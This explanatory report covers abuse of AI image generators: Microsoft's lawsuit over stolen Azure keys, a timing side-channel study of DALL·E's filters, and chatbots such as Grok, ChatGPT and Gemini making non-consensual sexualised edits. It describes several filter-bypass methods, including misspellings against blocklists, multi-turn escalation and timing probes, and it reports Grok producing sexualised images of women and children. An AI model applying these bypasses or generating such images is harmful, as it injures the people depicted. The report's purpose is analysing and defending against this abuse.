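Account enforcement is harder when the attacker is using a victim's account. Azure's abuse monitoring tracks how often a customer's prompts and pictures trigger the classifiers and how serious the detected content is. Microsoft employees may then review the flagged material. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

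That process makes sense when the customer is responsible for the abuse or can stop the user who is. If a thief is using the key, the email may alert the customer to the theft, but suspending the account punishes a business that may have made no forbidden pictures, and the thief can switch to another key. An operator therefore has to look for signs of theft as well as forbidden content. For example, if an insurance company normally requests 50 drawings of houses and cars a day, a sudden series of celebrity portraits would be suspicious even if every portrait were harmless.

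Neither the complaint nor the May 2025 article says whether automated monitoring, the customer or someone else first detected the stolen key. Microsoft eventually noticed the abuse, but the case does not show how well its monitoring usually works.

Microsoft could trace these pictures more easily than outsiders could trace the Swift deepfakes. Azure normally stores prompts and generated content for up to 30 days, and Microsoft's *Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content* (2024) says the company also gives DALL·E 3 images provenance metadata, which records where a picture came from. This metadata helped investigators trace the origin of many of the pictures they found. People can remove metadata from an image file, so a picture without it could still have come from Microsoft's service.

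### The website seizure and the lawsuit

The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group allegedly relied on. TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* reported that a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub also went offline. A seizure can disrupt people whom the image service's operator cannot name by removing their source of tools, but it cannot delete copies that users have already downloaded.

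The lawsuit also helped Microsoft investigate. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members of the group speculated about the defendants' identities and blamed one another. Some published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers received emails accusing particular people. One email claimed that a related service had more than 3,500 users, but its sender may have been trying to shift blame, so the figure is poor evidence of the network's size. Microsoft says that such tips helped it name defendants.

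Microsoft sued in Virginia partly because, it alleges, the group's software copied pictures to a computer there. It also argues that two internet addresses the group used depended on companies based in the state. These connections matter because most of the defendants appear to live abroad, and a court can issue binding orders only against people it has authority over.

In its complaint, Microsoft alleges computer fraud, racketeering, trespass and interference with its customer contracts. It also makes a trademark claim because the metadata in the abusive pictures, which helped investigators trace them, named Microsoft as their source.

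A more unusual claim relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans getting around technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Microsoft argues that Azure's software, including the software that runs its content filters, is such a work. It says the defendants broke the law by using stolen keys and by interfering with the filters' normal operation. The argument about keys depends on unauthorised access. If a court accepted the argument about filters on its own, the law might also apply to journalists and researchers who test filters through their own accounts.

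Microsoft seeks compensation, the defendants' profits and a court order against further abuse. As an alternative to proving its actual losses under the copyright law, it claims $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, which would total $500,000 to $6.25 million for each of its two copyright claims. Collecting the money from people in other countries could be difficult.

Microsoft presents the group's infighting as evidence that the lawsuit can deter abuse. Security expert Schneier (2025), in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, called the lawsuit "a positive move" but was not sure it would matter in the end. The arguments among members show that the lawsuit worried them, but Microsoft has published no measurements of abuse before and after it. The complaint also alleges that the group targeted other companies, including Google, and Microsoft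 cannot secure their services by revoking its own keys.

### The case since 2025

In May 2025, Microsoft said it was referring other people to law enforcement for possible criminal charges and might add defendants to its civil case. Law360's case page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), shows no judgment or settlement, but the only news report on it dates from January 2025. In *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations through June 2026, Microsoft says it cut off the group's revenue but gives no figures. The list includes arrests or prison sentences for some other cases, but no judgment or arrest for this one.

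If the defendants never respond, Microsoft could ask for a default judgment, which a court can grant without a trial. In an earlier suit against two unidentified defendants, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction (*Order*, 2021). A similar result here would strengthen Microsoft's power to act against the network's infrastructure, but it would be a weak test of the copyright argument because nobody would have opposed it in court.

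## 2025: What refusal times revealed about DALL·E's filters

Microsoft's complaint described the checks that Azure ran on DALL·E requests. For its own service, OpenAI had listed DALL·E 3's filters in 2023, but not the full order in which they ran. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper worked out a likely order for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from how long each took to refuse a request. They found that misspelling a forbidden word got it past DALL·E 2's blocklist but not past the next filter. They concluded that DALL·E 3 relied partly on a language model that toned requests down before the image model received them.

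### Why the timing of a refusal matters

A service that runs several checks in turn usually stops at the first one that fails. A blocklist can reject a prompt almost at once, but a check on the finished image can't run until the model has generated it. The time a refusal takes therefore indicates how far the request got. Security researchers call this kind of unintended evidence a side channel.

The researchers used OpenAI's API and ChatGPT, as any customer could. They collected 42 harmful prompts from earlier research, put them into 27 languages, and paired each version with each of three kinds of instruction, for a total of 3,402 test requests.

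### Misspelled words in DALL·E 2

The researchers chose 25 words and names that DALL·E 2 refused. Some were the names of political leaders, and others came from Rando and colleagues' work on Stable Diffusion's safety checker. DALL·E 2 refused every one within 0.25 seconds. It also refused an altered spelling of each, but those refusals always took more than 0.25 seconds and their timing varied much more.

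The difference in timing was far too large to be chance. The simplest explanation is that an exact-match blocklist caught the correct spellings, and a slower second filter caught the altered ones. The paper reports a total of 100 requests, which is too few for 25 pairs tested five times each, but its statistical test is consistent with 25 words in each group, so the error probably doesn't affect the result.

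Villa and colleagues could not determine how the second filter worked, but they suggest that it compared the prompt's embedding with those of forbidden concepts. Computing an embedding takes more computation than searching a list, so refusal times would depend more on how busy OpenAI's servers were. A text classifier could produce the same pattern.

In DALL·E 2, a misspelling defeated only the exact match, and the service still refused all 25 altered words. Earlier reports, which treated a service's filters as a single barrier, had given a different impression. In 2023, a user of Meta's stickers claimed that typos would eventually produce forbidden content, and in 2024 journalists reported that people had evaded Microsoft Designer's restrictions by slightly misspelling celebrities' names.

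The reports may still be accurate, because Meta and Microsoft used different models and ran their own checks. If a misspelling worked there, the service either had no second filter on the request or its second filter missed the altered name. Stories about bypasses also tend to come from people who succeeded, whereas the researchers recorded the failures.

But 25 words are a small sample, and the researchers apparently tested them alone rather than in full scene descriptions. If the second filter used one embedding for the whole prompt, unrelated detail might have weakened the match, as it did in Stable Diffusion's checker. Earlier academic tests had also found that DALL·E 2's filters were less effective against automated rewording.

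### Rewriting as a filter in DALL·E 3

OpenAI had already disclosed that ChatGPT rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3, partly to enforce its rules. Villa and colleagues measured how much this rewriting toned down harmful requests. They ran each original prompt and its rewritten version through OpenAI's Moderation API, which scored text from 0 to 1 in 11 categories of harm. They treated the 11 scores as an arrow, much like an embedding, and compared the arrows' lengths. If *o* is the arrow for the original prompt and *r* the arrow for the rewritten one, the change is

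(|*r*| − |*o*|) ÷ |*o*| × 100%.

In an invented example, a prompt scores 0.8 for violence, 0.6 for harassment and zero for everything else. The arrow's length is √(0.64 + 0.36), or 1. The rewritten prompt scores 0.12 and 0.09, giving a length of 0.15, so the measured harm has fallen by 85%. The two arrows still point the same way because the rewritten prompt has the same subject but expresses it less strongly.

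DALL·E 3 accepted 33 of the harmful English prompts. Their scores fell by a median of 84% and a mean of 64%. The mean is lower because some scores fell much less than the median, and some may even have risen.

These figures measure the wording of prompts rather than the content of pictures, so a fall of 84% does not mean that rewriting prevented 84% of the harm. In one example from the paper, a user asked for a starving child with broken bones. The rewritten prompt still described a malnourished young person with visible fractures, but it used gentler language and included a note about inspiring empathy. Its score fell by 98%, although the picture would presumably show much the same suffering.

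In July 2024, the researchers also got both the API and ChatGPT to reproduce what appeared to be their rewriting instructions. One rule in ChatGPT's version was to replace a named public figure with someone of similar gender and physique who did not look like that person. Another excluded the styles of artists whose latest work was made after 1912. The API's version also included an instruction to vary people's gender and descent, which ChatGPT's did not have. Language models can invent such instructions, but the rule about public figures matches what OpenAI had published.

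Rewriting also had weaknesses, because the language model and the image model sometimes interpreted the same sentence differently, and the safeguards were less reliable in some languages than in others.

### Whether rewriting came first

Villa and colleagues think that the other checks on the request ran after a language model rewrote the prompt. DALL·E 3's fastest refusal took about 1.07 seconds, compared with less than 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. Rewriting the prompt before running any filter could explain the difference, but so could a slow early filter.

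Another clue is that DALL·E 3 sometimes refused a prompt and later accepted the same one, or the reverse. An unchanged blocklist gives the same result every time. A language model that rewrites prompts can word them differently on each attempt, so a later filter may accept one version and block another. The language model may also refuse the request itself on one attempt and not on another.

Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes the same order for DALL·E 3 on Azure, with rewriting before content filtering. This makes the researchers' reconstruction more plausible, but Microsoft ran a separate service and may have arranged its checks differently.

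### Refusals after the picture was finished

Most of DALL·E 3's refusals through the API arrived within five seconds. A few more came at about 12.5 seconds, slightly later than the most common time for a successful picture. The researchers concluded that in these cases an output filter had probably blocked a finished picture. OpenAI had said in 2023 that DALL·E 3 had such a filter, so the timing mainly supports the expectation that it runs after the picture is generated.

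The researchers could see more detail in ChatGPT because its servers sent the rewritten prompt and some internal messages to the user's browser, although the page never displayed them. From these, they could tell when the language model had finished rewriting and when the picture arrived. A cutoff of 4.8 seconds separated the two stages with five errors in 362 measurements.

They then compared 40 refusals and errors in ChatGPT with that line. Messages about OpenAI's content policy came before the line, which suggests a check on the text. Messages about requesting pictures too quickly also came before it, as expected, since an operator has no reason to generate a picture before checking the user's limit. A third kind of message, sent to ChatGPT to report that DALL·E had experienced an error, always came after the line.

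Villa and colleagues suspect that these late errors came from the output filter blocking finished pictures. If so, ChatGPT reported a technical problem to users when the filter had blocked their picture. Users with innocent requests might have tried again without realising that the filter had made a mistake. But a real fault in the image model would also cause an error at this stage, so timing alone cannot show which of the two was responsible.

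### The same prompts in both systems

The researchers also sent 84 of their harmful prompts to both versions of DALL·E. The two versions agreed on 65, accepting 47 and refusing 18. DALL·E 2 alone refused another 8, and DALL·E 3 alone refused another 11. Their refusal rates were similar, at 26 and 29 out of 84, but they disagreed on 19 prompts, nearly a quarter.

DALL·E 3 accepted some requests that DALL·E 2 refused, so it was not applying an unchanged copy of DALL·E 2's filters to the user's request. It could still have applied them after rewriting the request, since rewriting might have removed whatever triggered DALL·E 2's refusal. To test this, the researchers took 100 of the most harmful rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted and gave them to DALL·E 2. It refused 23, so DALL·E 3 was not applying an unchanged copy of the filters after rewriting either.

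The second test is the stronger evidence. DALL·E 3 sometimes changed its answer to an identical prompt, so some of the disagreements among the first 84 could have been chance. Neither test shows which system was safer, because the researchers compared decisions about requests, and a refusal may be a mistake.

They also tested whether DALL·E 3 used the Moderation API to decide what to refuse. The API flagged 363 of their prompts, and DALL·E 3 accepted 19 of those. Villa and colleagues concluded that the API was not part of the refusal process, although OpenAI's 2023 system card lists it among the classifiers applied to ChatGPT conversations. Both can be true if OpenAI used the classifier only in ChatGPT or with a higher threshold. DALL·E 3 refused 95% of the flagged prompts but only 43% of the others, so the two systems often caught the same requests even if they worked separately.

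### Which parts of the reconstruction are inference

Villa and colleagues combined these results into a diagram with four stages. For the methods used at each stage, they also relied on earlier research and on OpenAI's system cards. The evidence for the stages varies in strength:

| Stage | DALL·E 2 | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites or refuses the request | Not present | Documented by OpenAI; its position before the other filters is an inference |
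| A filter checks the wording | Fast refusals strongly indicate a blocklist | Blocklists and classifiers documented; their position after rewriting is an inference |
| A filter compares the prompt's embedding with forbidden concepts | Slower refusals show a second check; its method is an inference | An inference from similar systems, with no test that isolates it |
| A filter checks the finished picture | No timing evidence | Documented; the late refusals fit it |

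The third stage matters most for comparing word-based and embedding-based filters, but it is also the least certain. The experiment shows that some part of DALL·E 2 detected altered spellings, but it doesn't show that embeddings were responsible.

### Reporting the leak to OpenAI

The internal messages in ChatGPT's web traffic were a security flaw in themselves, because they showed outsiders which stage had refused a request. The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI on 19 October 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it three days later. The researchers also sent OpenAI their paper before publishing it. They do not say in the paper whether OpenAI fixed the flaw.

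Even without those messages, differences in timing can help someone evade a filter. A refusal normally shows only that an attempt failed, but a slower refusal suggests that the latest prompt got further than the previous one, which helps that person decide what to change next. An innocent user learns almost nothing useful from the delay, because it doesn't explain the refusal.

### Six countermeasures

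The researchers first propose delaying refusals so that they take as long as successful requests. The service would pick a waiting time at random from its record of how long successful requests took, and hold the refusal until then. They showed that simple statistical curves could describe those times. Adding a random delay to each refusal would not be enough, because over many attempts the fastest refusals from an early filter would still arrive sooner than the fastest from a later one. The drawback of matching the times of successful requests is that a user whose harmless request hits a blocklist by mistake would wait perhaps 12 seconds to find out.

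The second is to delete the rewritten prompt from the conversation once the image model has used it. Comparing the original and rewritten prompts shows what the language model removed, and users cannot trick a model into revealing text it no longer has. But people often ask for a small change to the last picture, which is easier if the model still has its earlier description. The researchers therefore suggest restoring the text when someone requests a variation. Deletion would also make it harder for honest users to find out why a picture differed from their request. On Azure, Microsoft returned the rewritten prompt with every DALL·E 3 picture.

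The third is to translate requests into English, or another language the safeguards handle well, before checking them. This addresses uneven language coverage, but a poor translation could hide harmful meaning or make a harmless request look suspicious. Villa and colleagues think training on a more representative range of languages is the better long-term answer.

The fourth is to remember refused prompts for a limited time and refuse exact repeats immediately. This would save computing power and make timing measurements less reliable, since they depend on repetition to average out random variation. The memory has to expire because filters wrongly refuse some prompts. In DALL·E 3, where a second attempt at the same prompt sometimes succeeded, users whose harmless requests were refused by chance would also have to wait before a retry could work.

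The fifth is to send the user's browser only the information the page needs, which would close the leak the researchers found in ChatGPT. This has the fewest drawbacks of the six because users never saw the extra messages.

The sixth is to use the same filters for all of a company's image models. Outsiders could then learn less by comparing two models, and an older model would benefit from improvements made for a newer one. DALL·E 2, for instance, could have checked a prompt with DALL·E 3's CLIP encoder and then used its own encoder to make the picture. But the two encoders may represent a prompt differently, so the borrowed filter could miss something the older model would draw. A weakness in a shared filter would also affect every product.

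Most of these measures hide how the filters work without making them more accurate. This is in tension with the researchers' criticism of OpenAI for relying on secret internal filters, and with their recommendation that companies adopt shared filters that outsiders can evaluate. A company could reconcile the two by publishing its filters' general design and test results while concealing which check stopped a particular request. The researchers did not test any of the six measures on a working image service, so their effect on actual bypasses is unknown.

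Villa and colleagues also suggest future research on detecting suspicious sequences of requests, because someone probing a filter may send many similar prompts that alternate between refusal and success. They warn that a well-funded attacker could spread the attempts across many accounts, and that monitoring everyone's requests creates privacy risks.

### After DALL·E's retirement

Neither version of DALL·E is still available through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the company notified developers on 14 November 2025 and shut down DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on 12 May 2026. Microsoft had retired DALL·E 3 on Azure on 4 March. OpenAI recommended its newer GPT Image models as replacements and has since scheduled one of them, gpt-image-2, for retirement in February 2027.

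The measured times are therefore of historical interest. Villa and colleagues had warned, in an appendix on their data and code, that response times might change as OpenAI updated the models. The problem applies to any service that runs a quick check before a slow one and reports each refusal immediately. An operator can hide the difference in timing by making every refusal slow, or accept the leak and give users a quick answer.

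The result for misspellings still applies to exact-match blocklists in general. Whether an altered word leads to a forbidden picture depends on the checks that follow. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 now describes more of that sequence, with checks both before and after image generation. It also describes a successor to prompt rewriting, a "thinking" mode that OpenAI trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones.

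## December 2025–December 2026: Chatbots that edit photographs

In most of the cases so far, people described the picture they wanted in words. By late 2025, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok could also edit users' photographs, and people used all three to make photographs of clothed women show them in bikinis without their consent. A European Union ban on AI systems that make intimate pictures of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, but it does not cover bikini pictures.

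### Why a photograph is harder to check

A user who uploads a photograph of someone does not need to name them, so a filter that blocks celebrities' names, including altered versions, has nothing to match. The person may also be a colleague, whom no operator would have put on a list of blocked names. An operator could compare the face with pictures of famous people, but protecting everyone else this way would require a database of everyone's faces.

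The instruction may be harmless too. A woman shopping for a swimsuit might upload a photograph of herself and ask to see how one would look on her. A man might take the same photograph from her social media page and abuse the tool by submitting it with the same words.

A filter that sees only the text and the pictures must give the same answer to identical requests from the person in the photograph and from someone intending abuse. Suppose 1,000 people send such a request, 900 with photographs of themselves and 100 intending to abuse someone else's. Refusing everyone would stop all 100 abuses but also block the 900 harmless requests, while allowing everyone would stop no abuse. A better classifier would not help, because the input does not show which group a user belongs to. Real requests vary more than this, and some abusive users reveal their intent.

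Operators can look for other evidence, such as a live selfie that matches the upload or an account history that includes photographs of 30 different women. Asking for a selfie takes time and makes honest users give up some privacy. Operators could also refuse a whole category of edits, including the shopper's.

An output filter could compare the edited picture with the original photograph and refuse edits that expose more of the body. A filter that checks only the edited picture has little to go on, because the result looks much like a genuine holiday photograph. An embedding-based filter would correctly place the edited picture close to genuine ones.

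A filter that checks each edit separately can also miss a large change made over several turns. Suppose a model scores how revealing a picture is from 0 to 1, and the filter refuses any edit that raises the score by more than 0.2. Four edits that each add 0.15 would take a picture from 0.1 to 0.7 without a refusal. A limit of 0.4 on the score of each result would stop the third edit, which would bring the picture to 0.55. The operator therefore has to check each result, or compare it with the first upload, as well as read the latest instruction.

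### Bikini pictures from Gemini and ChatGPT

In December 2025, WIRED reported that users of Google's and OpenAI's chatbots were turning photographs of fully clothed women into what it called bikini deepfakes. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) reports that people often made and shared these images without the women's consent. Users exchanged techniques for making them with Gemini in a Reddit thread that has since been deleted.

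Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025) adds that Reddit banned a larger forum where users traded such tips. Closing a forum makes techniques harder to find but doesn't change which images either chatbot will generate. The article also reports that the companies' newest image models, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images, had made the alterations more realistic.

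Both companies prohibited sexually explicit content and altering someone's likeness without consent. An ordinary bikini picture is not explicit, so many of these pictures probably broke only the consent rule, which a filter cannot enforce by looking at the picture. They are uncertain examples of a bypass because outsiders cannot tell whether any filter was meant to stop them.

The forum posts are good evidence that some users succeeded, but not of how often.

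### What xAI allowed Grok to do

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. When users tag its account in a post, it replies publicly. In May 2025, an investigative report found that Grok was undressing people in photographs on request and posting the results, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos*. Grok then began refusing similar requests. At the end of 2025, X added a menu option for editing any photo with Grok.

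From late December, users flooded Grok's account with requests to alter photographs of women and children. The chatbot made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). That figure is based on separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. An anonymous news summary, *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*, gives the Center's estimate as 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days (about 190 a minute), including about 23,000 of children.

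These numbers measure the scale of the harm, not how well Grok's filters worked. Grok carried out plain requests in public, so most users probably had nothing to evade. The bikini pictures of adults mainly show what xAI allowed, or at least made little effort to stop. The pictures of children are harder to explain as a policy choice. They suggest that xAI either had no working check for them or had one that failed very often.

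AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for pictures and 20,000 of the resulting images. It found that 53% of the images were explicit, and of those, 81% showed women and 2% showed children, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026). The group sent some of this content to French regulators as possible child sexual abuse material. Its categories may differ from those used in the larger estimates, so the figures can't be combined.

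Some of the harm had little to do with nudity. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* describes a review of 500 Grok images made between 6 and 9 January. In about 5% of them, users had Grok either remove a woman's religious or cultural clothing or add it. A nudity filter would not block an edit that added a nun's habit, though the woman in the photograph may find it degrading. A filter that compared exposed skin before and after the edit would rate it as an improvement.

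### The January restrictions and what followed

xAI first limited the generation and editing of images in the week before 15 January. After a further change, only paying subscribers could create or edit pictures through Grok's account on X, according to TechSpot. A subscription reduces the number of users and ties each one to a payment, but it does not judge what anyone asks for.

On 14 January, X announced two rules, which the German broadcaster DW quoted. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis for any user, including subscribers. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that X would also block users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal, so the same request could succeed in one country and fail in another.

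The first rule avoided the problem of consent by blocking the whole category. It would also have blocked a woman's request to see herself in a swimsuit, but that is a small loss for an account that posts its pictures in public.

TechSpot soon mentioned reports that users could easily get past the restriction. PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* said Grok was still making non-consensual sexualised images in the week of the announcement.

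Reuters ran a more careful test, published on 3 February as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters gave Grok prompts designed to resemble real abuse. The security company Malwarebytes reports that Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round, and that in 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how the reporters told Grok that some of the photographs showed victims of abuse.

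Five days later, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. The fall may reflect a change at xAI, but with so few prompts it could also be due to chance.

The test removed the hardest part of the problem, which is that a filter usually cannot tell whether the person pictured has consented. Here the reporters stated in the prompt that the person had not. A language model that reads the whole request could have refused on that basis alone, and systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta did refuse the same prompts. Those refusals don't show how the systems would treat a user who said nothing about consent, as most abusers presumably would, and WIRED had reported only weeks earlier that some people got bikini pictures from Gemini and ChatGPT.

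Whether Grok's results were bypasses depends on where the January rule applied. X's statement referred to "the Grok account", which posts publicly on X. According to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*, the private chatbot still produced the pictures. Read literally, the rule did not cover the private chatbot, so its pictures showed a gap in the rule rather than a bypass. But Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) described the announcement as ending Grok's ability to make sexualised pictures of real people altogether. If xAI meant that, about four-fifths of Reuters' first prompts bypassed the rule.

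Regulators also had trouble finding out what xAI had changed. Thirty-five US state attorneys general asked the company how it was preventing such images, and California's attorney general sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The European Commission was assessing the changes as part of an investigation into X.

In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported that, of hundreds of public links from Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for making pictures and videos, dozens led to sexualised AI content. Some of it showed people who had not consented. The pages carried no time stamps, so some of the content may date from before the January restrictions. The links are also a poor basis for estimating how often the filters fail, because Grok Imagine apparently doesn't make its results public by default. But they do show that Grok's website was still serving such pictures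 months after X had promised to restrict their production.

### Mindgard's February finding about intimate images

Two further reports about ChatGPT came from Mindgard, a British company that sells red-teaming, the practice of trying to make AI systems break their rules so that developers can fix the weaknesses. Alarming findings are good advertising for such a company, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation, though it doesn't make the findings false.

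The first report, Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), found that ChatGPT could produce sexualised images of both invented and real people. The pictures became more explicit over several steps, so the weakness came partly from checking the conversation piece by piece. Mindgard says it discovered the weakness on 1 January 2026, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February.

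OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Mindgard then told the BBC that another approach still worked, and showed its reporters a new picture made that way. The picture shows that the fix was incomplete, but a single example can't establish whether the fix had made success rare.

Mindgard published its findings 22 days after reporting them to OpenAI. Security researchers often wait 90 days, although the operator of a hosted service can change its filters much faster.

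### The BBC's June report on violent images

The second finding concerned violence and did not depend on a photograph of a real person. In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard had slightly altered a popular prompt meant to produce funny results, and that ChatGPT had responded with graphic pictures. The pictures showed badly injured and dead people, a frightened woman who had been tied up, and nudity. The BBC saw some of the pictures and how the researchers had prompted the chatbot, but did not publish the wording.

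Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, was particularly concerned that the prompt did not specify a subject. Like the car accident prompts that gave Shane Jones sexualised pictures in 2024, it contained little that a check for forbidden requests could detect. Garraghan said the AI had produced the material of "its own volition", but Jim Nightingale, the researcher who found the problem, said the pictures reflected the data OpenAI had used to train the model.

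These pictures reached Mindgard, so OpenAI's check on finished pictures must have either missed them or judged them acceptable. Consent does not explain this failure, because the people in the pictures were invented and a viewer can recognise a bloodied body without knowing anything about who requested the picture.

The second possibility is plausible because OpenAI's rules contain exceptions. The document describing how ChatGPT should behave forbids extreme gore except where a scientific, historical, artistic or similar context makes it appropriate. A filter that applies such a rule has to assess a picture's purpose as well as its content, and a misleading context could lead to the wrong result. A simple gore classifier would avoid that mistake, but it would also block a medical illustration or a battle scene for a history lesson.

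Mindgard had alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believed OpenAI had since tried to block the prompt, but they could easily get around the change. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers replied that further small changes to the wording still produced concerning pictures.

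This resembles the pattern at Microsoft in 2024, when each new block stopped the reported wording and users looked for another. The evidence here is weaker, because Mindgard has not published a success rate to support its claim about the small changes, and OpenAI continued to add safeguards afterwards. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence and was not involved in the research, called the contest "a game of cat and mouse".

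### The July report on Grok

In July, Mindgard told Axios that the technique behind the violent ChatGPT pictures also worked on Grok. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, Grok produced images of nude women and bloody body parts from a simple prompt that didn't explicitly ask for them. A video Mindgard shared showed the technique still working the weekend before the article was published.

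When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true. If the technique works one time in ten, someone who makes five independent attempts has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing only refusals. But "eventually" could describe a technique that OpenAI or xAI would need to fix urgently or one that works once in 1,000 attempts, and Axios didn't report which kind this was.

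It is also less clear that the pictures broke Grok's rules. SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, warns in its terms of service that the chatbot may respond with sexual situations or violence if a user chooses certain features or uses suggestive language. Mindgard says the prompt did not ask for such material, so an innocent user who typed something similar would have good reason to complain. Still, the warning suggests that SpaceXAI tolerates some content that OpenAI forbids. SpaceXAI did not answer Axios's request for comment.

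Axios described Grok's pictures as more stylised than ChatGPT's. Garraghan said people could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of real people, but Axios did not report that anyone had done so.

### The Take It Down Act

Laws against sexual deepfakes predate these chatbots. California and Virginia passed theirs in 2019 and 2020, and the UK made sharing intimate deepfakes a priority offence in 2023, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

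The main US federal law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers realistic AI pictures as well as genuine photographs. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required websites and apps that host users' posts to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

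The act does not require the company behind an image generator to install a filter. Its 48-hour deadline for removal starts only after someone has published the picture and the victim has found it, and a picture can spread widely in that time. One post of the Taylor Swift deepfakes had tens of millions of views in less than a day.

The person in the picture knows whether she agreed to it and can say so in her request, which gives the law information that a filter lacks. But the law's definition of an intimate picture generally requires nudity or sexual conduct, so most bikini edits fall outside it.

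### The European ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban certain generators directly. The ban covers AI systems that make or alter realistic pictures, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

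A provider (the company that puts the system on the market) can break the law in two ways. It may intend the system to produce such material, as the makers of "nudification" apps do. It may also offer a general system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, where such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Jarovsky (2026) quotes the full conditions in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

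The second route applies to chatbots such as Grok and ChatGPT. The regulation's introduction lists measures that could count as safeguards, including cleaner training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and pictures, and systems for detecting abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The law therefore doesn't require a perfect filter, and a single picture that nobody can reproduce probably wouldn't show a violation.

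Providers must also account for people who try to bypass their safeguards without significant technical modification. Rewording a prompt clearly requires no such modification, but deleting the safety checker from an open-weights model is harder to classify because it takes only a small change to the software. Under the regulation, corrective measures should be reasonable given how a system is distributed, for example as an open-source release.

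This gives disclosures like Mindgard's legal weight, because a provider must correct misuse that it has observed or that others have reported. If a researcher demonstrates a repeatable way to make intimate pictures of real people, the provider would struggle to defend sending an automated reply and fixing nothing. The duty would not have covered the violent pictures in the BBC's report, which showed invented people.

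Under the regulation, providers of systems intended to make intimate pictures are expected to collect the consent of the person shown and be able to demonstrate it. Someone can then inspect a record of consent, so a filter doesn't have to infer it from a photograph. A user might still submit false consent, so the effectiveness of this safeguard depends heavily on how the provider verifies it.

The ban's largest omission is realistic, partially nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, even though such pictures prompted it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a report by Politico, says that lawmakers acted after the outrage over Grok's images, which included one of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. As described, the ban wouldn't cover that picture. This exclusion makes the rule easier to apply and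 protects tools for trying on clothes, but it leaves much of what women complained about in January to other laws and to the companies' own policies.

*How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) describes the ban as covering both people who create false intimate content and the companies that develop the systems. The rule for users is narrower, however. The regulation prohibits use only when a "deployer" intends to make the forbidden material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home may therefore escape this ban, although national criminal law may still apply.

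A different European law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. These requests could affect apps whose makers are hard to find, since an app store can remove an app without locating its developer.

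Fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. So a nudification app with a turnover of €1 million would face a maximum fine of €70,000, which may be less than it earns from breaking the law.

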